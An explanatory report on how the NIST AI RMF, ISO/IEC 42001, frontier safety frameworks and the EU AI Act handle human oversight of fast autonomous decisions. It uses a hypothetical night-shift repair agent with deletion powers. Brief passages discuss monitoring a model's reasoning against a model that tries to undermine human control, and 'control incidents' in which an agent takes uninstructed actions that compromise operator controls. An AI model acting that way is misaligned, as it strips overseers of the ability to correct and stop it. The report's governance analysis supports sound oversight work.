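# Human Judgment in Real-Time Autonomous Decisions: What AI Risk Frameworks Cover and What They Leave Out

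## What it means to keep human judgment in a decision made in real time

An AI risk framework is a law, standard or guide that sets out how organisations should identify, reduce and monitor the risks of AI systems. For example, the European Union's AI Act is binding, while the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary. Both call for human oversight, in which an organisation assigns people to monitor a system and intervene when necessary to reduce its risks.

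When a system only drafts or recommends, the person assigned to oversee it has a familiar job, close to an editor's. But many systems now act on their own. An AI agent, which carries out a task over several steps by taking actions itself, can change files or make payments while nobody is watching. Other systems make thousands of decisions an hour. It is much less obvious what the person overseeing these systems should do, or when.

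A framework's risk architecture is the sum of its parts, usually roles, a classification of risks, controls, monitoring, records and an incident procedure. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) sets out a typical sequence of describing the situation in which the organisation will use the system, assessing the risk, and then choosing a form of human oversight to match. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, is more concrete. It lists documented roles and escalation procedures, mandatory training, decision logs, audits of a sample of those logs, and root-cause analysis after a failure.

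Human oversight is one of these controls. The EDPS warns against relying on it too heavily. In its view, a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm has a deficient design, and the organisation should not use it until someone has fixed the design.

### Presence and judgment

An organisation can assign a person to oversee a system and still get no human judgment. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe a person whose job is to approve decisions the computer has already made, in a process that was never meant to take the person's opinion into account. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call such a person's choices "pseudo-options". Their examples are a stop button that malfunctions and a workplace that ignores the person's actions by default. Even a working button may change little.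 The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes that if people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it (automation bias), the decision is in effect automated, even when a person signs it.

An organisation needs to keep preserved judgment, a condition in which a person with the time, information, competence and authority to decide otherwise can change what the system does. No single source supplies exactly these four conditions, though the EDPS checklist has a heading for each. John McDermid, in the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), held that people can override a machine only where they have time, knowledge and skills. Sterz and colleagues use four different conditions. They hold that the overseer (the person assigned to monitor, approve, correct or stop the system) needs causal power (their action makes a real difference),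 epistemic access (they know enough about the risk and how to avert it), self-control, and fitting intentions (they want to avert the risk).

| Condition | University of York | Sterz and colleagues | EDPS checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Time | Outside the definition; time pressure can undermine epistemic access and causal power | Time for review |
| Information | Knowledge | Epistemic access | Explainability |
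| Competence | Skills, and part of knowledge | Outside the definition; makes the other conditions likelier | Expertise |
| Authority | Not listed | Part of causal power | Authorisation |

Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as one of sixteen factors that help or hinder an overseer. That seems about right for software that ranks university applicants. For a system that acts in seconds, time is probably the first condition to fail, so it is listed separately here.

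Intentions are harder to account for, because the four conditions cover what an organisation can supply and do not guarantee that anyone will act on it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, staff in theory had both the power and the understanding to override the system, according to the EDPS. But management wanted a high volume of notices, and many staff passed them without proper review.

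Each condition can be missing while a person is formally "in the loop".

Doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had little time to judge the claims they refused. An algorithm compared diagnoses with a list of approved tests and flagged the mismatches for refusal, and company doctors then signed the refusals in batches. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, found in internal documents that over two months in 2022 the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna called it "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. The patients had already had their tests and the bills could have waited, so the shortage of time came from how the company had organised the work rather than from the decisions themselves.

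Civil servants in the Netherlands lacked the information they needed to judge cases flagged by an algorithm. The Dutch tax authorities used it to pick out childcare benefit claims that might be fraudulent, and a civil servant had to review each flagged case by hand. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) records that nobody told the civil servant why the system had given the claimant a high risk score.

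The other two cases come from the EDPS. The first is a failure of competence in the Basque Country, where police officers and judges use a tool called EPV-R to score the risk of severe violence by an intimate partner. Reportedly, they often lacked the training to interpret the scores, and some just followed them. In Poland, between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it because they feared scrutiny from above.

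Real failures usually involve more than one missing condition. Former Cigna employees said that the doctors also saw no patient records, and the Polish advisers also had too much work and too little training. Meeting one more condition would not have fixed either arrangement.

Human judgment can still be worth the trouble. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* cites a study of more than 32,000 medical scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2% of cases, and nearly 90% of those overrides were correct.

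### An AI agent on the night shift

A hypothetical company depends on a large set of live computer systems, and an AI agent looks after them at night. When a fault appears, the agent reads the logs, works out a likely cause and repairs it. It can restart services, change settings and delete storage. One engineer is on call at home with a phone and a laptop.

The agent's three powers carry different risks. A restart briefly interrupts a service, which usually comes back. A changed setting may look harmless for an hour and then break something else. Deleted storage may be gone for good. Each action also has a decision window, the time between when someone can first see what the system intends to do and when nobody can prevent the effect any longer. If the agent announces a deletion ten seconds before carrying it out, the window is ten seconds, but the engineer may need several minutes to wake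 up and log in.

A longer window helps only if the other conditions hold. An engineer whose only account of the fault is the agent's own summary may end up clicking "OK" like an automaton, which McDermid warns can happen when knowledge is available only from the system. The engineer on duty may also lack competence, if they know networks but the fault is in a database. And an engineer who must call a manager before halting a repair lacks authority until the manager answers.

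Engineers may not be able to understand some changes even with hours to review them. Manheim and Homewood argue that real-time oversight of AI-written code changes in complex systems is not meaningful, because very often even the people developing a system do not understand what a change will do. Changes to settings in a large live system can be just as hard to understand. In those cases, tests and limits on the agent would help more than an extra hour of review.

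People usually describe such arrangements by where the human stands in relation to "the loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. The European Commission names three approaches in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group wrote for it in 2019. The definitions, reproduced in *Human Agency and Oversight*, are these:

- Human in the loop: a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The guidelines add that in many cases this is "neither possible nor desirable". At the hypothetical company, the agent would wait for the engineer before every repair.
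- Human on the loop: a person can intervene while designers are building the system, and monitors it in operation. The engineer would watch a live feed of repairs and step in when one looked wrong.
- Human in command: a person oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its wider effects, and decides when and how to use it. The head of infrastructure might decide that the agent may restart services at night but may never delete storage.

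Writers do not keep to these definitions. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* describes a human on the loop as monitoring behaviour and outputs in real time, but leaves out design. Kandikatla and Radeljić illustrate human in command with a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's predictions about safety in a clinical trial, which looks more like human in the loop by the Commission's wording. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) points out that the term "human in the loop" alone covers anything from trivial monitoring to involved interaction.

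So the label only describes where a person stands in the process. Somebody has to check separately whether that person has the time, information, competence and authority to change the outcome.

### Three layers of oversight

A more useful definition came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Under this definition, one or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. The work may be spread across an organisation and supported by technology. Its effectiveness depends on whether it makes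 harms less likely and less severe.

An engineer with a job title, a dashboard and a stop button satisfies most of that definition, but under its last clause the oversight is effective only if it reduces harm from bad repairs.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, people halt, change or override single outputs before harm occurs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In the systemic layer, people look across many cases and then retrain the system, redesign it or reorganise the work around it. In the compliance layer, people enforce legal and contractual duties. (The paper describes compliance oversight as real-time monitoring too, but its example, a hospital's compliance officer who uses patient reports to order retraining, is slow work.)

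At the hypothetical company, the on-call engineer is the real-time layer. The systemic layer includes a team that reviews a month of the agent's repairs, notices that it restarts one service far too often, and changes its instructions. The compliance layer includes a compliance officer who checks whether the agent has accessed customer records in breach of a contract. All three provide human oversight, and the team's review may well prevent more harm than the engineer does, but neither the team nor the compliance officer can restore storage that the agent has already deleted.

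Reviews after the event may be enough to satisfy a framework's requirement for "human oversight". Even if those reviews are good, people may have no way to affect a decision as the system makes it. Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems made of many interacting AI agents, which may need guardrails before deployment instead. McDermid similarly concluded in 2019 that where people lack the time, knowledge or skill to override a system, their control lies in deciding beforehand whether to let it run.

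### What to ask of a framework

Wang (2026) argues in *The missing layer of AI governance is the human one* that the EU AI Act and the NIST framework govern markets and organisations, and that neither was designed for the moment when a person must decide whether to trust a particular system with a particular decision. The argument is based on nearly a hundred conversations with people who deploy AI, and it introduces a method from Wang's forthcoming book, so it is better taken as a hypothesis than as a finding.

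There is already some evidence against the sweeping version. The EDPS checklist goes well below the level of markets and organisations. It includes a maximum workload per shift, a measurement of how quickly operators react, and authority to halt the entire system without fear of reprisal. However, the EDPS designed it as a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not for formal compliance checks. Malaysia's proposed right to human review, as the World Economic Forum article describes it, would require a reviewer with the authority and competence to overrule the machine. The article's description does not mention the other two of the four conditions, time and information.

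The complaint needs testing against each part of the architecture separately, because a single verdict on "the frameworks" would hide differences like these. A rule that the company must name an on-call engineer requires only that oversight exist, while a rule that the agent must hold a deletion until the engineer has had time to read the fault record places a requirement on the decision itself. The test for each part is whether the framework requires only that oversight exist, or also that it work within the time the decision allows.

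## What the voluntary risk frameworks cover

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for voluntary use by organisations of any size, in any sector. Its core is a list of outcomes that an organisation should achieve to manage AI risk well, such as having a policy on oversight or having tested a system in realistic conditions. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sorts the outcomes into four functions and numbers them, so GOVERN 3.2 is the second outcome in the third category of the Govern function.

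| Function | What the organisation does | Outcomes closest to a live decision |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, assigns accountability and builds a culture that takes risk seriously | Risk training (GOVERN 2.2); oversight roles (GOVERN 3.2) |
| Map | Establishes the system's purpose, setting, limits and likely effects, then decides whether to go ahead | Operator proficiency (MAP 3.4); oversight processes (MAP 3.5) |
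| Measure | Tests the system before deployment and regularly in operation | Monitoring in production (MEASURE 2.4); response times for failures (MEASURE 2.6) |
| Manage | Puts resources into the most serious risks, responds to incidents and recovers from them | Deactivation (MANAGE 2.4); appeal and override (MANAGE 4.1) |

NIST expects most users to start with Govern, then go to Map, then to Measure or Manage, and to repeat the process as the system and its setting change. Only a handful of the outcomes are about the people who watch a system while it runs. The rest cover matters such as testing, suppliers, privacy and the communities a system affects.

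### The provisions on people

Under GOVERN 3.2, an organisation should have policies and procedures that define and distinguish "roles and responsibilities for human-AI configurations and oversight of AI systems". A human-AI configuration is any division of work between person and machine, from fully manual to fully autonomous. NIST publishes a Playbook of suggested actions for each outcome. The Playbook entry for GOVERN 3.2, which myctrl.tools reproduces, separates the people who oversee a system from the people who use it, and suggests proficiency standards for both kinds of work. The distinction is useful for the hypothetical company whose AI agent repairs its computer systems at night, because an engineer who supervises the repairs needs different skills from a developer who reads the agent's summary the next morning.

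Under MAP 3.4, the organisation defines, assesses and documents processes to ensure that operators and practitioners are proficient with the system's performance and trustworthiness, along with any relevant technical standards and certifications. The Playbook chapter, NIST's *Map*, suggests certifying people to operate a system within defined contexts, telling them what lies outside its operational boundaries, and including them in tests under conditions like those of deployment. It also suggests checking that the system's output is "interpretable and unambiguous" for the decision that follows. NIST acknowledges there that questions remain about how best to combine people and automation.

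MAP 3.5 covers human oversight in a single sentence: the organisation defines, assesses and documents its oversight processes in line with the policies it made under Govern. The outcome sets no standard for the assessment, so an organisation could assess whether its oversight process is complete, legal or affordable without finding out whether it works.

The Playbook goes much further. In critical systems and high-stakes settings, NIST considers it "of vital importance" to evaluate how effective oversight procedures are before deployment. It suggests testing them for validity and reliability, and retesting after any extensive change. This is probably the best evidence in the framework against the complaint that it neglects operational judgment. If the company followed the suggestion in good faith, it would have the agent announce a harmless mock deletion in the middle of the night and compare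 the engineer's response time with the ten-second window. But the suggestion is optional even for a voluntary framework. NIST describes the Playbook as neither a checklist nor a set of steps to follow in full, and lets organisations use as many or as few suggestions as they like.

The other conditions for preserved judgment get uneven treatment. On information, MAP 2.2 calls for the organisation to document the system's knowledge limits and how people may oversee its output, in enough detail to help them make decisions. This is helpful background, but it is general and written before the event. An engineer deciding about one deletion also needs to know what is on that storage volume.

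The heading of the GOVERN 2 category addresses authority, calling for the right people to be "empowered, responsible, and trained" to manage AI risks. The Playbook's chapter on Govern adds effective challenge, in which experts with enough authority and stature question important decisions and can change them. NIST applies this to decisions about design, implementation and deployment. An expert may therefore have the standing in March to oppose giving the agent deletion rights, while the engineer on call in June has no clear right to stop a deletion.

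MEASURE 2.6 comes closest to addressing time explicitly. It calls for safety metrics that reflect real-time monitoring and "response times for AI system failures", and for evidence that the system can fail safely, particularly if someone makes it operate beyond its knowledge limits. A company could reasonably read this as a reason to measure how quickly its engineers react. However, response time is counted from a failure. If an agent quickly deletes the wrong volume without any error message, the failure isn't visible until someone notices the missing data, when it is too late to stop the deletion.

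NIST was more open about these difficulties in Appendix C of the framework, on human-AI interaction, which sets out four issues for further consideration and research:

- Organisations need to define and distinguish human roles clearly. Some systems may need no human oversight at all, such as models that improve video compression, while others may specifically require it.
- People bring cognitive biases to the design and use of AI systems, and a system's opacity can make the effects worse.
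- The results of combining people with AI vary. In some perceptual tasks the AI amplifies human bias, and the pair makes more biased decisions than either would alone. A well-organised team can do better.
- People interpret the same output or explanation differently, depending on their preferences, traits and skills.

The appendix ends with two research needs that directly concern overseers. NIST writes that the degree to which people are empowered and have incentives to challenge an AI system's output "requires further studies". It also suggests that data on how often, and why, people overrule deployed systems "may be useful to collect and analyze". Both help determine whether an overseer exercises any judgment, but in 2023 NIST listed them as research needs and did not make either a separate outcome in the core.

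A revision could change this, but none has appeared. NIST still described the update as in progress at the end of August 2026, and version 1.0 was still the current text in early December. Under the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, NIST is to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a note the agency has since added to its *Executive Summary* (2023). That instruction doesn't mention oversight of live decisions, but it may still affect GOVERN 3.2, which is in a category about workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. NIST will presumably have to rewrite the category's heading, and it may move GOVERN 3.2 elsewhere.

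### ISO and the AI developers

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It specifies an AI management system, which is the policies, processes and reviews an organisation uses to control its work with AI. The standard has more force than the NIST framework because an outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets it.

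The standard follows the plan-do-check-act cycle also used in ISO's standards on quality and information security. The organisation first examines its situation, sets an AI policy, and assesses risks and impacts. It then puts controls into operation, audits them, has senior managers review the results, and corrects what went wrong. The cycle may take months or a year, so it suits slow, systemic oversight and has little to do with any single repair.

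A NIST crosswalk matches NIST's own outcomes to ISO's clauses and shows how much the two overlap. It pairs risk training with ISO's clause on competence, and executive responsibility for AI risk with the clauses on leadership, AI policy and management review. The match is looser for GOVERN 3.2, on oversight roles, where the corresponding ISO material includes guidance on processes for responsible design and development. A company could have an excellent design process without clearly defining who oversees the agent while it is running.

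Annex A of the standard lists controls for the organisation to choose from, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out. Three of the controls are for responsible use of AI: documenting processes for it, setting objectives for it, and making sure that people use each system in line with the intended uses in its documentation. The guidance in Annex B gives examples of human oversight, including a reviewer who checks outputs and has the authority to override the system's decisions. ISO therefore covers authority more plainly than NIST's core does, although in guidance rather than in a control. The organisation decides how much time the reviewer has.

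ISO also has a more specialised document, ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. Its scope includes whether people can observe a system's state, how control passes from the system to a person, and what resources that transfer takes. This is much closer to the engineer's problem, since an agent may keep working while the engineer is still logging in. But an organisation can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001 without applying TS 8200. In 2025, ISO was still drafting ISO/IEC 42105, guidance specifically on human oversight.

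AI developers publish voluntary frameworks, usually called frontier safety frameworks, for their own most capable models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have taken broadly the same approach. The developer sets thresholds for capabilities that could lead to severe harm, such as giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. It then tests its models, and any that reach a threshold need stronger safeguards. The frameworks mostly cover decisions about securing and releasing a model, so they affect the hypothetical company only indirectly, through the model inside its agent. There is some overlap with decisions made while a model is in use. For example, Google DeepMind's 2025 framework discusses automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning as a defence against a model that tries to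 undermine human control, but an ordinary mistaken repair would probably pass that kind of check.

### The night shift after full compliance

Suppose the hypothetical company achieves every outcome in the NIST core and also gains certification to ISO/IEC 42001. It would then hold roughly these documents:

- an AI policy that senior managers have approved, and an inventory of AI systems with an entry for the agent
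- a description of the agent's purpose, scope and knowledge limits, and an assessment of whom a bad repair could harm
- a chart of roles that names the on-call engineer as overseer and a manager as the person accountable
- training and competence records for the engineers
- a procedure for human oversight, with a record that someone assessed it
- test results and safety metrics, including response times when the agent fails
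- a monitoring and incident plan that covers override, recovery and who may switch the agent off
- audit reports and minutes of management reviews

All of these measures are worth having because someone will be responsible for noticing, and able to withdraw the agent, if it starts to misbehave over several weeks.

At 2 a.m. one night a disk is nearly full. The agent concludes that one storage volume contains only old logs, announces that it will delete the volume, and begins a ten-second countdown. The engineer's phone buzzes. The company can have every document in order without having settled any of the following:

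- Does the deletion go ahead if the engineer does not reply?
- How long does the engineer need to wake up, log in and understand the fault, and who compared that with the ten seconds?
- Can the engineer check what is on the volume without relying on the agent's own summary?
- If the engineer knows networks and the fault is in a database, who else is awake?
- May the engineer stop the repair without a manager's approval, even if stopping it takes a customer's service offline?
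- What happens if four other alerts arrive in the same minute?

Both frameworks allow the company to answer these questions in its oversight procedure, and a conscientious company would. But a less careful one could write that the on-call engineer "monitors the agent and intervenes when necessary", assess that sentence against its own policies, file it, and satisfy the wording of MAP 3.5 equally well. Certification is of limited help, because an auditor of a management system mainly checks that the organisation has the required processes and follows them, so if the company's procedure allows ten seconds, the auditor will look for ten seconds.

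Both frameworks have specific provisions for competence, which they cover best of the four conditions. They give the weakest coverage to time, the condition a fast-acting agent is most likely to take away.

### General on purpose

NIST appears to have left this detail out deliberately. Its stated aims for the framework include being "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive", and it also calls the framework "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic". This approach makes sense because no single waiting time would suit every use. Waiting five minutes for a person to review each decision would make AI video compression useless, while five minutes might be too short for an engineer to investigate a storage fault. A framework full of numbers would also go out of date quickly.

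On this view the detail belongs in profiles, which adapt the general outcomes to a particular setting. NIST describes profiles for a use, such as hiring, and profiles for technologies or activities that many sectors share, such as large language models. An organisation can also describe how it manages risk now in a current profile and how it wants to manage risk in a target profile, then work to close the gap between them. The hypothetical company could write a target profile that requires an engineer to read the fault record before any deletion goes ahead.

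The reply seems right about the core, but it answers the criticism only if the profiles contain the detail. Nearly four years after the framework's release, there is little evidence that they do.

NIST's main published profile, from July 2024, covers generative AI. Its suggestions under MAP 3.4, as listed in myctrl.tools' *MAP-3*, include evaluating whether operators can understand where content came from, adding modules on digital content transparency to training, and testing people's proficiency separately from the system's capabilities. The suggestion to continually monitor the outcomes of human-AI configurations would suit the night shift well, but the rest mostly suit a person reading text or looking at images.

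The same profile adds five actions under GOVERN 3.2. According to tagcai's *Human Oversight for Generative AI*, they address independent evaluation, organisational roles, acceptable use, user feedback and recourse, and threat modelling. These topics do not include the time a reviewer has. The commentary argues that the actions make oversight easier to test. It adds that a reviewer may only appear to make the final decision when the system has already framed the issue and ranked the options.

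Two other NIST profiles are unfinished. The one for critical infrastructure, where operators often have to act quickly, might suit the company best. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists it as a concept note from April 2026, and the profile is meant to guide operators towards specific practices. The other, on AI and cybersecurity, has reached a preliminary draft, but NIST ties it to its separate Cybersecurity Framework, and it covers security rather than the judgment of overseers.

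In February 2026 NIST launched a separate programme for AI agents, the AI Agent Standards Initiative. It is to develop standards and guidance on interoperability, identity and security, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury described two early steps: listening sessions with the financial, health care and education sectors, and a concept paper from a separate NIST centre on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. With reliable authorisation, a company can deny an agent permission to delete storage, but authorisation does not help an engineer judge an action that the permissions allow.

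The NIST centre that leads the initiative, since renamed, also wrote the more concrete *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) with the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. (US federal agencies now use "super intelligence", or SI, for what they used to call AI.) The document contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

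Several of the practices would immediately improve the night shift. The company would give the agent only the access its tasks require and set explicit limits on it. It would write down responses to defined scenarios and have software enforce them. It would also build ways to block or terminate the agent quickly, and rehearse using them. Most of these measures rely on judgment that people exercise beforehand.

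NIST, NSA and CISA are concerned with agents that go beyond what people have allowed. They define a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. If a company permits its agent to delete old logs, and the agent misidentifies a volume and deletes customer records, it may have stayed within its permissions. The loss would be a disaster for the company, but it might not count as a control incident.

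More specific guidance has come from outside NIST. The University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity has written a risk-management profile for AI agents, organized under NIST's four functions. It includes points where people can intervene, routes for escalating problems, and ways to shut an agent down. This supports the view that profiles can supply the missing detail, though a company that adopts only the NIST core does not have to use the Berkeley profile. Singapore's framework for agents gives more detail on which actions should wait for human approval.

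Sector regulators can also fill in detail. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), a US bank regulator, has written a framework for examiners who inspect banks' use of AI. Its main principle is that controls should be stronger when the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse are greater, with less weight given to the AI's technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. By the same reasoning, the hypothetical company should worry more about the agent's power to delete storage than about how sophisticated its diagnoses are.

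One of the sixteen components of the OCC's framework covers human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls, so bank examiners have a specific reason to look at them. But the OCC presents its considerations as illustrative. Higher-consequence uses "may warrant" more direct human oversight, and the examiner judges how much is enough. This lets an experienced examiner use good judgment, but a bank cannot tell from the principle how long a payment should wait.

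Profiles also don't settle how organisations divide responsibility for an agent. GOVERN 3.2 has each organisation define its own roles, but an agent usually involves several organisations. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. Its summary, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying. At the hypothetical company, the firm that trained the model, the firm that built the agent and the company itself could each have a complete chart of roles and still assume that one of the others had chosen the ten-second countdown.

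## What EU law requires of human oversight

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The hypothetical company is the deployer, and the firm that built the night-shift agent is the provider. The firm that trained the model inside the agent has separate duties. Article 14 sets out what oversight the provider must make possible, and Article 26 covers what the deployer must do.

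Both articles cover only systems in the Act's high-risk class, and neither applies before December 2027. An agent that repairs an ordinary company's computers would probably fall outside that class. But if the company runs an electricity network and the agent also repairs the systems that keep the network from overloading, Article 14 would probably apply, because the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists safety components in critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses.

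### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, as worded on 27 July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". This does not clearly require anyone to oversee each decision as the agent makes it. An engineer who watches each repair is overseeing the agent while it is in use, but so is a team that reviews last month's repairs while the agent keeps working.

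Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This applies to both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and particularly to risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The paragraph clearly covers the harm from a repair that cuts power to a hospital, but not from one that only costs the company money.

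Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the ten-second deletion countdown, the provider could program the agent to wait until an engineer consents. It could instead instruct the company to keep an engineer at a screen all night, but the engineer would still have only ten seconds to respond.

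Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable the overseer to do:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

The fourth ability is the closest to preserved judgment. An engineer who is asleep during a ten-second countdown to a deletion cannot decide anything in that particular situation. A regulator could reasonably object to the countdown on that ground, even though the paragraph doesn't mention time. However, all five abilities apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and a provider might reply that the engineer can still reverse the deletion from a backup.

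The paragraph also requires only that the overseer be enabled to oversee the system. *Human Oversight*, a technical guide to the Act, points out that a person's readiness to act on what the system shows them is only an implicit requirement.

Paragraph 5 is much stricter, but it covers only remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a camera at a stadium matches a visitor to a list of banned fans, staff cannot turn the visitor away because of the match alone. If the two reviewers disagree, the deployer may not act on the match. The EDPS checklist has a similar check for any decision with legal effects or a high impact on individuals' rights, though it provides for a tie-breaker.

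The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border forces are among the most likely users of such systems, so this exception may remove the check where a wrong match would do the most damage.

### The deployer's duties

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out nothing more about the overseer's position. Of the four conditions for preserved judgment, the deployer must supply competence and authority, while Article 14 makes the provider responsible for much of the information. Neither article makes anyone responsible for ensuring enough time. A deployer could read "support" as including a manageable workload, or just as easily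 as meaning a help desk.

The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. This duty would get a dangerous agent switched off after a run of bad repairs, but it would be less useful to an engineer dealing with a single deletion.

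Lawyers disagree about whether deployers must carry out the oversight measures that providers design. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that deployers don't have to. On their reading, the duty to follow instructions does not clearly cover setting up complex oversight, and the monitoring duty requires only passive observation and suspension.

The deployer probably must implement the human oversight measures that the provider specifies, but may choose how. Article 26(1) requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that the deployer follows the provider's instructions. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", and it would be odd to protect that freedom if the deployer could ignore the measures. But if the provider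 specifies only that an engineer should "monitor the agent", the deployer has very little to implement.

### Oversight and residual risk

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the life of a high-risk system. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible. It must then put controls in place for the risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires these measures to bring the remaining, or residual, risk to a level "judged to be acceptable". According to the German engineering association VDE, the provider may not put the system on the market if the overall residual risk is not acceptable.

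Human oversight can be one of those controls, but the residual risk then depends on how many errors the overseer catches. Suppose the provider estimates that the agent will wrongly choose to delete something important once in a thousand nights, and assumes that the engineer will catch nine out of ten such errors. The residual risk is then one lost volume in ten thousand nights. If the engineer is asleep and catches none, the real risk is ten times higher than the one the provider accepted.

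Article 9 provides some protection against this. The provider must give due consideration to the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer, and to the likely context of use. It must also test the system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand. If the provider's safety case relies on the engineer, it would make sense to test the engineer's part too, but the article requires tests only of the AI system and lets the provider set the thresholds.

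"Acceptable" also has no settled meaning. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting it through established principles of risk regulation, including keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable. Under that principle, a provider that could cheaply replace the ten-second countdown with a hold would have trouble defending the countdown.

### Possible oversight and effective oversight

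| Provision | Key words | What they demand |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14(1) | "can be effectively overseen" | A design that makes effective oversight possible |
| Article 14(2) | "shall aim to prevent or minimise" | A purpose, without a required result |
| Article 14(3) | "commensurate with the risks" | Stronger measures for riskier systems, without a minimum |
| Article 14(4) | "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" | Abilities for the overseer, whether or not the overseer uses them |
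| Article 14(5) | "separately verified and confirmed" | Two people's actual judgment before the deployer acts |
| Article 26(2) | "necessary competence, training and authority" | Suitable people, without a test of how well they oversee |
| Article 9(5) | "judged to be acceptable" | A result for the system's overall risk, which may depend on oversight |

Only the two-person rule requires human judgment before a live decision can proceed. The word "effectively" in Article 14(1) sets a standard for the system's design, and an oversight arrangement that could never work would fail it. But a provider can meet that standard with a system that a rested, well-trained engineer could oversee, even if the deployer then gives that engineer forty systems to watch.

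None of these provisions sets a minimum time for review, a maximum workload or a level of performance for the overseer. The EDPS warned in 2025 that regulators who rely on overly simple assumptions about oversight may create duties that are unclear or not detailed enough. Its checklist covers workload and reaction time but is not binding.

### Agents outside the high-risk class

The Act has no separate category for AI agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the ordinary rules for AI systems and general-purpose models apply to them, and that the high-risk requirements apply only to agents classified as high-risk. An agent is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU safety laws. It is also high-risk if its intended use falls within one of the eight areas in the Act's Annex III, which include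 employment, education and access to essential services.

An agent that ranks job applicants or scores people for credit is therefore likely to be high-risk. Agents that write software, answer customers' questions, order office supplies or repair an ordinary company's servers generally are not, so Article 14 does not apply to them. Speed, autonomy and the power to do irreversible things do not by themselves make an agent high-risk, so the original night-shift agent could wipe out a company's records without being in that class. A program that only sorts CVs probably is high-risk, even though it cannot act on anything.

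The class was meant to be narrow. While preparing its proposal for the Act, the Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements, a figure the European Commission (2025) still gave in its answers to common questions. The estimate predates today's agents, so it is weak evidence of what share of them is exempt.

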